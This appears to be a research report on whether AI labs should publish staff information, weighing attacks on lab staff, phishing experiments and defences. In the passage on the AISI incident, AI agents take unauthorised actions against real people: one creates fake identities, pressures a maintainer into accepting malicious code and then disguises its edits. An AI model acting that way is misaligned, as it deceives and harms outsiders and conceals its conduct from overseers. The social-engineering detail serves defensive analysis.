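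The pretext required no research, since anyone who builds a popular product expects complaints about it. OpenAI had many hundreds of employees by then, so an attacker who wrote to fewer than ten had probably selected them, although a small campaign is also less likely to attract attention. Proofpoint said at the time that it had linked the recipients to the organisation through open source research, so the attacker could have done the same. Work addresses are often easy to guess from a name, while personal addresses are more likely to come from an old paper, a personal website or a leaked database than from a lab's staff page. This case counts as suspected.

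### A name as a disguise

Attackers can also use a lab employee's name to deceive other people. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) describes how TA419, the company's name for a China-aligned group, impersonated prominent economists and AI figures in July 2026 to steal logins. They included Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House science office.

*AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) describes how the emails invited experts at think tanks, universities and law firms to join an AI policy committee or contribute to a report on export controls. The attackers asked only for a reply at first, and sent a link after the target had answered. The link led to a fake Microsoft login page, which passed the victim's details to Microsoft's real systems. The victim could then complete a genuine second login check while the attackers captured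 the resulting session.

The same group had already posed as a senior Anthropic employee in February, when it asked a think-tank analyst for feedback on the military's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The subject was a good choice because it was controversial at the time and an analyst might well have expected Anthropic to want opinions on it.

The most useful person to impersonate is someone the recipient has heard of but does not know well. If the recipient has never heard of the supposed sender, the name adds no credibility to the invitation. If the two write to each other every week, the recipient may notice an unfamiliar address or a change of tone. Senior people at frontier labs fit this description for much of the policy world, as do politicians. In 2025 another China-aligned group posed as the chair of a US House committee on competition with China, according to The Hacker News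 (2025). A reporter who works with ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, said of spies who had impersonated her that "they are using the credibility of the investigative reporters".

This kind of attack is easy to overlook when a lab decides whose names to publish, because the lab naturally focuses on threats to its own systems, which an impersonator may never touch. The attack harms the analyst who loses control of an email account and, to a lesser extent, the person whose reputation the attacker used, neither of whom decided what the lab should publish.

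However, keeping staff names secret is a poor way to protect outsiders from impersonators. An impersonator needs a name that outsiders recognise, so most of the names at risk belong to people who give speeches, testify and sign papers. These are also the people whom advocates of openness most want labs to identify. An obscure engineer's name could help a caller deceive the engineer's colleagues or the company's help desk, who recognise it, but it would not have impressed a think tank. A lab could protect outsiders better by publishing the email domain its staff use and giving outsiders a way to check unexpected messages.

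Parker's government career is public, so this case counts as shown, at least for her. The Anthropic employee's name was probably public too, but it is unclear where the group found it. The recipients were also easy to identify, because people who work on AI policy publish their opinions under their own names.

Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, puts the number of targets at fewer than ten, and Otto notes that Proofpoint did not say whether the group got into any accounts. The company based its attribution on the malware, the servers and the choice of targets, and did not directly link the group to the Chinese government. China has repeatedly denied hacking of this kind. Proofpoint thought the group wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy rather than steal technology. If so, the case shows spies using a lab's reputation but gives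 little evidence of how they would go after its secrets.

### Employees with access

An employee carried out the best-documented theft of AI secrets from a frontier developer, without impersonating anyone. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. According to his indictment, he began copying confidential files in May 2022. He pasted their contents into the notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, which helped him escape notice. The files covered the design of Google's chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together to train a model.

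While still at Google, Ding became involved with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he founded. Prosecutors said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work while he was in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage is the more serious offence because the thief must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

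Ding's job gave him access to the files, so this case counts as one in which public information about Google's staff did not help the attacker. But public information did help Google catch him. According to the indictment, the company learned in December 2023 that he had presented himself as the chief executive of his own start-up at an investors' conference in Beijing. It then searched his network activity and found the uploads, which it had apparently missed for more than a year and a half.

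On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The recorder's contents were encrypted. Prosecutors charged an engineer, a Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. The case is still before the courts.

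The alleged preparations matter most for the question of openness. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the complaint describes the engineer repeatedly using a productivity tool to ask about the company's building addresses, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. A staff page might name the executives, but it would not show which room they used or when. Public staff information plays no part in the prosecutors' account of this case either.

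The engineer had no authority to attend meetings in that room, where executives often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. If the charge is true, OpenAI's internal restrictions may have kept him from documents containing the information he wanted but left him a way to overhear it. The room had no camera when the recorder was placed there. OpenAI later installed one, which the FBI says filmed the engineer checking behind the television.

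OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors later claimed to have found dozens of recordings of meetings, at least one involving representatives of a foreign government, along with AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). They also allege that he discussed Saudi AI projects with a member of the royal family. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors also claim that a Saudi military official bought business-class tickets for the engineer's wife and son to leave the United States.

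None of this establishes that he was spying for Saudi Arabia. In October a magistrate judge kept him in custody, finding a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On November 24 the same judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. He would pay half and three long-standing friends would guarantee the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reported that the judge cited insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government.

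The defendant's lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence to support the theory" that he was stealing trade secrets. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was over. The day after the ruling, they asked to have his release revoked, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a federal judge would hear the request on December 3.

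The two sides' claims conflict less than they appear to. The defendant could have recorded many meetings without giving the recordings to anyone, and prosecutors do not have to prove that he passed on a secret or worked for a foreign state to convict him on this charge. Even if they later prove a Saudi connection, that would not show that a published staff list had helped, because a government can often find its own citizens at a foreign company through relatives, embassies and professional contacts.

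### Applicants under false names

An attacker who has no willing insider at a lab can try to get hired there. Constantin reports that Anthropic wrote in its 2026 share filing that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. This statement partly describes something that has already happened, whereas many of the risks companies list in such filings are remote and included partly to protect against lawsuits. The statement does not specify who the applicants were or whether Anthropic hired any of them.

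North Korea's government sends skilled IT workers to apply for remote jobs under stolen or invented identities, mainly to earn money. An accomplice in the United States receives the company's laptop and keeps it running at home, so the worker appears to be logging in from there. In June 2025 the Justice Department said such workers had found jobs at more than 100 American companies. The following month a judge sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping workers who got jobs at more than 300 companies and brought in $17 million.

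Besides collecting a salary, some of the workers access sensitive files or load malware. In one of the cases announced in June 2025, prosecutors said that an overseas accomplice had opened restricted technical files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. In 2024, KnowBe4, a security training company, interviewed a North Korean applicant four times by video, checked the stolen identity he was using and hired him. He began loading malware as soon as he received his laptop, and the company's security staff cut the laptop off.

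These applicants rely on public information to learn that a job exists. A job advert can also show them which skills to claim, and staff profiles might help them invent a convincing career or prepare for an interview with a particular manager. But the identity they steal usually belongs to someone with no connection to the employer. No account of the Arizona or KnowBe4 cases suggests that a staff page was decisive, so information about existing employees counts as absent in both.

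A lab cannot stop advertising jobs, but it can make a false identity harder to maintain. The North Korean method depends on the worker never having to appear in person, so a lab could defeat most versions of it by meeting new employees face to face and handing them their laptops at the office. An intelligence service that wants to steal research would do better to send a qualified person under their real name, and these measures would not stop that person, who could pass an identity check.

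### Stalking, threats and violence

Staff who appear in public also face dangers other than theft. Constantin mentions a Russian charged with stalking staff at Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software to governments and armed forces. Palantir is not a frontier lab, but spies might want to watch its staff for similar reasons. The charge alone does not show how the accused identified or located anyone, so it is unclear whether public information helped.

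In November 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had told employees to stay inside its San Francisco offices because of an alleged threat by a man previously associated with the protest group Stop AI. The group responded that it was committed to non-violence. OpenAI advised staff to remove their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with the company's logo. Removing names from a website would offer little protection against an attacker who is angry with the whole company, because they could target anyone wearing its logo.

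In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's Sam Altman. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man. They allege that after the attack he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down, and that he had a document containing names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The origin of this alleged list is unclear. Company websites name executives but generally don't give their home addresses, so property records and data brokers are more likely sources.

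Altman would be famous whatever OpenAI put on its website. It is harder to decide whether to name a head of safety whom few people outside the field would recognise. Accountability is a good reason to name that person, but doing so may expose them to a new risk, at home as well as at work. A lab can reduce the risk by paying for home security and for the removal of addresses from data brokers' listings. It should also discuss the risk with employees before making them the public face of a controversial subject.

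### A break-in that deceived nobody

Attackers can reach a lab employee's account without knowing anything about the employee. In September 2026, the security firm Hacktron described how it had done this at OpenAI. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* identifies the attackers as three researchers in India. They were looking for flaws to report, and OpenAI later paid them $6,500 for the flaw in its own systems.

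*Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) describes two software flaws that the researchers used in sequence. The first was in the way Discourse, the software that runs OpenAI's public support forum, processed uploaded images. It let the researchers take control of the forum's server. The second flaw, in the system that lets people log in to several services with one account, then gave them access to the ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) accounts of people who had logged in to the forum.

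Some of those people worked for OpenAI. The researchers entered one employee's account, which was connected to the company's private code on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing software. To prove they had access, they used the employee's Codex account to propose a harmless change to an internal project. They avoided looking at anything sensitive. They reached the internal code less than 72 hours after they began investigating the image flaw.

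In this account, nobody at OpenAI clicked on a link, took a call or approved a login. The employee had only logged in to the company's own forum, which is ordinary behaviour. The researchers did not need a name, a job title or a team chart, so they did not rely on public staff information. Training staff to recognise fraudulent messages would not have helped, but limiting what a coding agent's account could open might have.

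Claude did part of the technical work. An earlier version helped to find the image flaw but could not produce a reliable attack against Discourse in its standard form. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the researchers had a working attack overnight. If AI keeps making such flaws easier to find and use, attackers may have less need to deceive anyone, and hiding staff information will protect a lab from a smaller share of attacks. But defenders can find the same flaws, and a lab can repair software much faster than it can change how its employees respond to someone convincingly posing as a colleague. OpenAI fixed its part of this flaw about 14 hours after receiving the report.

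### What nobody has confirmed

| Case | What the attacker needed to know | Where the facts came from | Public staff information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing of AI staff, 2024 | Names, roles and email addresses | Unknown | Suspected |
| Emails to AI policy experts, 2026 | Who was well known and who worked on AI policy | Public careers, at least in part | Shown |
| Ding at Google, 2022–23 | Where Google kept its designs | His own job | Absent |
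| OpenAI recorder, 2026 (alleged) | Rooms and calendars | A productivity tool | Absent |
| North Korean applicants | Which jobs were open | Job adverts | Absent |
| Palantir stalking charge, 2026 | Who the staff were and where to find them | Unknown | Unclear |
| Attack on Altman's home, 2026 (alleged) | His address | Unknown | Unclear |
| Hacktron at OpenAI, 2026 | Nothing about individuals | Not needed | Absent |

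Public staff information clearly helped the attacker in only one case, which targeted people outside the labs and used names that no lab could have hidden. The most serious cases involve insiders, though this may partly reflect who gets caught. American police can arrest an engineer in San Francisco, but a foreign intelligence officer who studies a lab's author lists from abroad will probably never stand trial. A lab that blocks a well-researched phishing email also has no obvious reason to disclose the attempt. Prosecutions therefore make insiders look more common than they are, relative to outsiders who use public sources.

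No lab or government appears to have publicly confirmed that an attacker stole the weights of a frontier model, but weights have leaked after companies shared them with outsiders. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In 2024 Mistral, a French developer, said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. These leaks show little about whether anyone can take weights from a lab's own servers.

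Accusations of model theft often concern distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. It doesn't require the original model's weights or any knowledge of who works at the lab. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Trump administration accused Chinese actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, using proxy accounts to question the models and avoid detection. DeepSeek had already allegedly used distillation on ChatGPT.

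A theft of weights could easily stay hidden, because the thief leaves the originals in place and can run the copy in private. Labs also have reasons not to disclose breaches. OpenAI did not tell the public about a 2023 breach of its internal forum until a newspaper reported it the next year. SB 53 would not necessarily require a lab to report stolen weights to the state, let alone to the public.

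Thefts of algorithmic insights are probably even harder to detect. A model of a trillion numbers, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. Copying it at 100 megabytes a second would take more than five and a half hours, which gives a lab's monitoring systems a reasonable chance of detecting it. An hour of compressed speech takes up about 15 megabytes, and a researcher who explains an idea over dinner transfers no file. Publicly known cases are therefore least informative about bribery and elicitation, the methods that would benefit most from a list of who works on what.

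## What experiments show about targeted phishing and its defences

Victims rarely learn what an attacker read about them, so real cases can't show how much a public profile helps the attacker. An experimenter knows what went into each message and can count how many people clicked the link. However, the people in these experiments were students, university staff and other workers. Employees of AI labs may be warier, or more used to strangers writing to them about their research.

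### What personal detail adds to an email

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show that public profiles help phishers a great deal. For the experiment, the researchers recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, by offering a $5 gift card. Each person gave an affiliation and a field of study. The researchers told them to expect targeted marketing emails and did not mention phishing.

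For about half of the participants, an AI agent searched the web and compiled a profile of the person's work, interests and colleagues. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In another 8% the agent found the right person but little of use, and in 4% it found the wrong person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model now well out of date, then wrote an email based on the profile. Of the people who received these emails, 54% clicked, or 56% when a human could correct the email first. In a control group that received a generic email, 12% clicked.

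Much of the gap between 12% and 54% may come from a more attractive offer rather than from facts about individuals, so the gap does not measure what the profiles added. Human experts wrote a single email for the fourth group of 25 people, inviting students from any field to apply for research jobs, and it also got 54%. The experts needed to know only that the recipients were students or researchers. The control email was spam that the researchers had toned down until email providers stopped blocking it.

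The groups were also small. With about 25 people in each, 12% is three people, and the true rate behind the 54% result could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. Click rates for generic emails also vary between experiments. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) reported rates between 19% and 28% in a similar test of 112 people.

A much larger experiment found lower click rates. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested about 7,700 staff at a German university. The researchers started with only email addresses, entered each one into a search engine, and used small AI models to turn the first five results into a profile and an email. This cost about three cents per person. Around 10% of recipients clicked on the personalised emails, compared with 4% for generic ones. A researcher who spent seven minutes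 on each of 100 other staff members achieved a 24% click rate.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. However, most people who received the generic emails had no public information online, and they clicked on those emails less often than people with such information. A fairer comparison includes only staff with public information, of whom 32 of 547 clicked on a generic email (5.9%) and 330 of 3,177 on a personalised one (10.4%), about 1.8 times the rate. This difference also partly reflects the subject of the emails, because the personalised ones typically offered conferences or collaborations, while the generic ones concerned a password or a staff survey.

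The results also depended on how much the search had found about each person:

| Public information about the person | Clicked on a generic email | Clicked on an AI-personalised email |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) |
| Middle | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) |
| Most | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) |

Personalisation hardly helped against the people with the longest profiles. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models lost distinctive details when they paraphrased long profiles. They found that 70% of the emails to this group shared very few key words with the profile, but so did 62% to 65% of the emails to the others. That difference seems too small to explain a halved click rate. People with long profiles, such as senior professors, may instead ignore invitations from strangers because they receive so many. Well-known AI researchers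 might do the same.

A lab shouldn't rely on this result. The email-writing model was small enough to run on a single graphics card, and in a brief trial ChatGPT produced better profiles. The university had also warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the click rates. On the other hand, the researchers had their emails bypass the spam filter, though this may not have mattered much because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when they tested it.

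### Which details help

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, tried to separate the effects that different facts about a target have on phishing. They asked 180 American workers about their jobs, had an AI model write phishing emails using more or less of this information, and asked the workers what they would do with each one. When the model was given only the workplace, participants said they would click 31.9% of the time. The rate was 36.4% with a name and job title added, and 36.3% with job responsibilities as well, but neither was clearly different from 31.9%. When the model was also given a coworker's name and a shared project, the rate was 43.0%.

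This matters for labs because a staff page usually gives a name and title, while a paper's author list identifies coworkers and a shared project. On this evidence, the paper would help a phisher more than the staff page would. But participants knew the emails were fake, and what people say they would do is a poor guide to what they do in a busy inbox.

Participants had also supplied the personal details themselves, so the details were mostly right. An attacker who relies on old web pages will make more mistakes, which arouse suspicion. One participant rejected a message about lesson plans because they did not write lesson plans. In about a third of their comments on personal details, participants described the details as a reason for doubt.

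Some of the material most useful to attackers, such as public social media posts, is outside a lab's control. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes a test in which people rated AI-written emails that drew on such posts as less suspicious than real spear-phishing emails. The researchers did not measure clicks.

### Finding the people to target

Public information also helps an attacker decide whom to write to. For *Panning for Gold* (2017), Edwards, Larson and colleagues interviewed six professionals whom companies hire to test their staff with deceptive emails, calls and visits. The testers said they needed a named person with a job title, or a person's position in the company structure, to start any of these attacks. They considered social media posts and hobbies useful extras. This requirement applies mainly to attacks on chosen individuals. Some real attackers manage without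 names, such as the callers who persuaded whoever answered the phone to give them access to Salesforce records.

Edwards and colleagues then built a tool to measure how much information a company exposes. It starts from the company's web address, collects contact details from the site, picks out probable employees among the company's social media connections, and looks for the same people on other networks. They ran it on 13 water, gas and electricity companies and found enough information to start email and phone attacks against 12 of them. Every phone number and email address came from the companies' own websites, while social media revealed employees' photographs, friends and daily routines.

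The tool made many mistakes. In a test on law firms, only 58% of the people it identified as employees were on the firms' staff lists. Nobody tried to attack the 12 companies, so the study measured their exposure but doesn't show how much danger it created. A lab could still use a similar tool to find out what its own publications add to its exposure, by running the search with and without its staff pages and comparing the facts found.

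AI agents can now do this research and act on it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, discovered this by accident in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

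In the most serious case, an agent researched the people who maintain a public software project, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept malicious code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. When someone challenged the code publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

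AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions led an agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise legitimately. AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The incident therefore shows that a model can carry out such a campaign, but not how often one would succeed. It also shows that code review is a useful defence, because a reviewer can reject the code without discovering who really sent it.

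### How many people have to resist

An attacker usually needs only one person to make a mistake. If each of *n* people independently clicks with probability *p*, the chance that nobody clicks is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Type of email | Click rate | 3 targets | 10 targets | 50 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, Heiding and colleagues | 12% | 0.32 | 0.72 | Above 0.99 |
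| AI-personalised, Heiding and colleagues | 54% | 0.90 | Above 0.99 | Above 0.99 |
| Generic, Czybik and colleagues | 5.9% | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| AI-personalised, Czybik and colleagues | 10.4% | 0.28 | 0.67 | Above 0.99 |
| Written by a researcher, Czybik and colleagues | 24.2% | 0.57 | 0.94 | Above 0.99 |

Personal details are most useful to an attacker when only a few people have the access the attacker wants. With 50 targets, even a poor email will probably persuade someone, so a better one adds little, but the quality of the email makes a large difference when there are only three.

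Knowing who those few people are helps an attacker even more. Suppose three of a lab's 2,000 employees can copy the weights of its best model. An attacker who knows their names and sends each of them a generic email has a 32% chance that at least one clicks, based on Heiding and colleagues' rates. An attacker who doesn't know their names and sends the more persuasive email to ten random employees has only about a 0.8% chance that someone with access clicks. If 200 employees had access, that chance would be 43%. Concealing who has access therefore protects a lab much more when few people have it.

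The attacker could instead email all 2,000 employees. Heiding and colleagues put the cost of an automated email at about four cents, so this would cost roughly $80, and the attacker would not need to know which three people have access. But any recipient could raise the alarm. The attacker could also break into any employee's account and look up the three from inside, as Twitter's attackers did in 2020 to find staff with the tools they needed. Secrecy about who has access works best if the lab notices mass mailings quickly and restricts what ordinary accounts can see.

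These calculations treat clicks as independent, but colleagues share habits and training, so they are more likely than strangers to all fall for the same trick or all resist it. If everyone behaved identically, a 54% click rate would mean a 54% chance of at least one click, however many people received the email. For three similar people, the true chance is probably between 54% and 90%. It falls further if one person warns the others.

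Not every click gives the attacker a working login. If one in ten did, the attacker's chance of success with three targets would fall from 0.32 to 0.04 with the generic email and from 0.90 to 0.15 with the personalised one. The attacker would still be about four times as likely to succeed with the personalised email, but would usually fail. Good defences can therefore make public information much less useful to an attacker, although it would still help.

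### Training

Staff training is a common defence against phishing, but the evidence that it works is weak. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at a large American healthcare organisation. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees, and tested both annual courses and training built into the phishing exercises. They concluded that both offered "limited value".

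heise online's *Improvement of only 1.7 percent* puts the reduction in failures at 1.7%. Even if this means 1.7 percentage points, which is the more generous reading, it would only lower a failure rate of 10% to 8.3%. The chance that at least one of ten targets fails would drop from 65% to 58%.

One reason may be that people hardly look at the training. Two of the researchers made this point at a security conference, in *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* (Dameff and Mirian, 2025). Employees who completed interactive lessons did better in later tests, according to the University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training*. But people who finish an interactive lesson may be more careful to begin with, so the lessons may not explain the whole difference.

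Rozema and Davis (2025) reached a similarly negative conclusion in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*. A poster on their research describes a study of about 4,000 people at a financial technology company, so the result doesn't seem limited to hospitals.

Staff can still help by reporting suspicious emails. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), an earlier experiment with 14,733 employees of one company, found that training after a failed test did not help, but that combining employees' reports was an effective way to detect phishing campaigns. One report can protect colleagues who have not yet opened the email.

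Personalised emails may weaken this defence. If every employee receives a different message, a report about one is less useful for finding the rest, though defenders can still look for a shared sender or web address. Francia and colleagues also found that, among people who would not have clicked, 37% said they would report the least personalised messages, compared with 28% for the most personalised.

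### Twilio and Cloudflare

Changing how people log in appears to help much more than training them. In the summer of 2022, attackers sent similar fraudulent texts to employees of two technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare. The attackers convinced some Twilio employees that their passwords needed changing, as ITPro's *Cloudflare scuppers Twilio-like cyber attack with hardware keys* reported, and got into Twilio's internal systems.

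Cloudflare's *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022) describes a July 20 attack in which at least 76 employees received texts within a minute, some on their personal phones. The texts linked to a copy of the company's login page. Cloudflare never established how the attackers got the phone numbers, and it found no sign that anyone had broken into its staff directory.

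Three of the 76 employees, about 4%, entered their passwords. At that rate, the formula gives a 95% chance that at least one of 76 people will do so. The attackers did not need to tailor the message to each employee, because they had so many people to try.

As in the 2020 attack on Twitter, the attackers could log in to the real page with whatever employees typed into the fake one. The fake page prompted employees for a one-time code as well as a password, and HotHardware's *Cloudflare Details How It Thwarted The Same Smishing Attack That Stung Twilio* presumes that the attackers used such codes to get into Twilio.

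Cloudflare required a hardware key, a small device used to log in, instead of such codes. The browser gives the key the page's actual address, so even if an employee mistakes a fake page for the real one, the key produces nothing that works on the real site. The attackers tried the stolen passwords on Cloudflare's real login page but could not get past the hardware key requirement.

The comparison between Cloudflare and Twilio is not a controlled experiment, and Cloudflare's quick response may also have helped. Its employees began reporting the texts almost immediately, and within about three minutes its security team had confirmed that company devices were blocking the fake site. Cloudflare also sells security products, so it had a reason to present its defences favourably. But its login records are stronger evidence than the comparison, since they show that the attackers had correct passwords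 and still could not get past the hardware key requirement. Cloudflare said it had seen no successful phishing attacks since it began requiring the keys.

Hardware keys don't stop every attack that begins with a fraudulent message. The attackers who targeted Cloudflare had also set up their phishing page to download software for controlling a victim's computer remotely. No employee got that far, and Cloudflare said its other defences would have stopped the software. A key also wouldn't have helped the companies whose employees approved a malicious Salesforce application, because those employees were using their own accounts.

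### Help desks

A lab that uses hardware keys must be able to replace lost ones, and an attacker can ask for a replacement. There is much less evidence on how well help desks check callers' identities than on phishing emails. Five of the six testers whom Edwards and colleagues interviewed used deceptive phone calls in about half or more of their assignments. They said the calls usually worked and that in most assignments they obtained at least one set of login details or other information they wanted. The testers were reporting their own success, and they did not separate calls to help desks from calls to other employees.

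The testers recommended that companies use a challenge-and-response check on IT support calls before anyone discloses information. The check fails if an impostor knows the response, as Lapsus$ callers did when help desks asked personal questions.

An impostor can also call more than once. In the earlier example, the desk gives in to one in 20 callers who know the manager's name and the employee's travel plans. Over 20 independent calls, such a caller would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A caller who knew only the employee's name, and succeeded one time in 200, would have about a 10% chance. If the desk required an in-person check that one impostor in 10,000 could pass, the chance would be about 0.2%, whatever the impostor knew. A desk that notices repeated requests about one account would be fooled less often than these figures suggest.

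None of these researchers compared different identity checks at a real help desk, so the argument for checking in person rests mainly on reasoning. A lab could test it quite cheaply by hiring people to call its own desk, giving some of them only public facts and others no facts, and counting how many get a reset. Comparing the two groups would also show how much the lab's public information helps a caller.

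### Attacks that these defences do not stop

Hardware keys and identity checks are designed to keep out people who pretend to be employees. They do little against bribed or planted employees, who have working keys, or against elicitation, which needs no login. Training might help more against elicitation than against phishing if it made clear which details are secret, but the phishing trials did not test this.

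Once a lab has strong login and help-desk checks, the case for withholding names rests more on preventing bribery and elicitation. The click rates in these experiments are almost no evidence of how often bribery would succeed, because clicking on an invitation is very different from agreeing to sell an employer's secrets.

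## At which security level openness has to be limited

How much a lab has to hide from people who want to bribe its researchers or draw secrets out of them depends on who those people are. An intelligence service can spend a year befriending an engineer, which a petty criminal can't do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes and describes what a lab would need to stop each class from stealing its models. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to algorithmic insights. Neither study is about what labs should publish, but both list security measures by level, so a reader can look for the level at which protecting a secret starts to restrict what a lab and its staff say in public.

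### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) and defines them by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Starting position | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure | Professional hacker |
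| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Crime syndicate, industrial spy, disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Foreign intelligence agency |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states |

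Each class has a matching security level (SL). A lab at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attacker, and it keeps all the measures of SL1 and SL2. SL5, the top level, is defined less firmly, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. In 2024, RAND wrote that no lab could yet achieve it.

An intelligence agency differs from a crime syndicate mainly in having the powers of a state, since both have about $100,000 per person. The most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a lab that interests one of them should treat OC4 as an ordinary risk rather than a worst case.

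OC3 also includes insiders, who have little money but already have access. RAND put them in the same class as crime syndicates because stopping either takes a similar investment. SL1 and SL2 are therefore not meant to stop dishonest employees, who are one of the biggest risks for a lab at SL2.

The 2024 study lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, ranging from unpatched software to a military takeover of the building. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. They scored each vector from 1 (up to a 20% chance that one operation succeeds) to 5 (over 80%), assuming that the victim was an ordinary technology company with only SL1 defences. Bribery scored 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Planting a job applicant scored 1 for every class up to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. These scores are rough averages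 of opinion, but they suggest that a list of who works on what would add little to an amateur's chances of bribing someone, which are low anyway. It would be more useful to a syndicate or a state, which has a good chance of recruiting somebody once it knows whom to approach.

Recruiters can hide whom they work for and, as RAND points out, invent a cause to suit the target. For instance, an employee who thinks the lab should be more transparent may believe they are helping someone who shares that goal. Excessive secrecy could make that story more persuasive.

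### Secrets that fit into a conversation

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for algorithmic insights. Of these, 38 largely follow the earlier list and six are new:

- eliciting secrets in conversation
- approaching former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding recording devices inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets

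Most of the additions matter because a glimpse or a remark can reveal an idea but not a set of weights. The study cites a 2016 experiment in which hired testers tried to capture sensitive information by sight at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

Public information about staff is most useful to attackers for elicitation and for approaching former employees. Attackers can often identify former employees from changes in author lists. These people may not realise that what they remember is secret, and they no longer have a security team to ask. Names are of little use for poisoning training data.

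The evidence for the new list comes mainly from a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended, another ten contributed remotely, and the researchers interviewed eight experts at greater length. The panel judged social engineering feasible for every class of attacker, even OC1, along with using exposed credentials, exploiting badly configured systems and getting secrets from former employees. The phishing experiments fit that judgement, since emailing everyone at the hypothetical 2,000-person lab would cost $80, only 8% of an OC1 attacker's budget.

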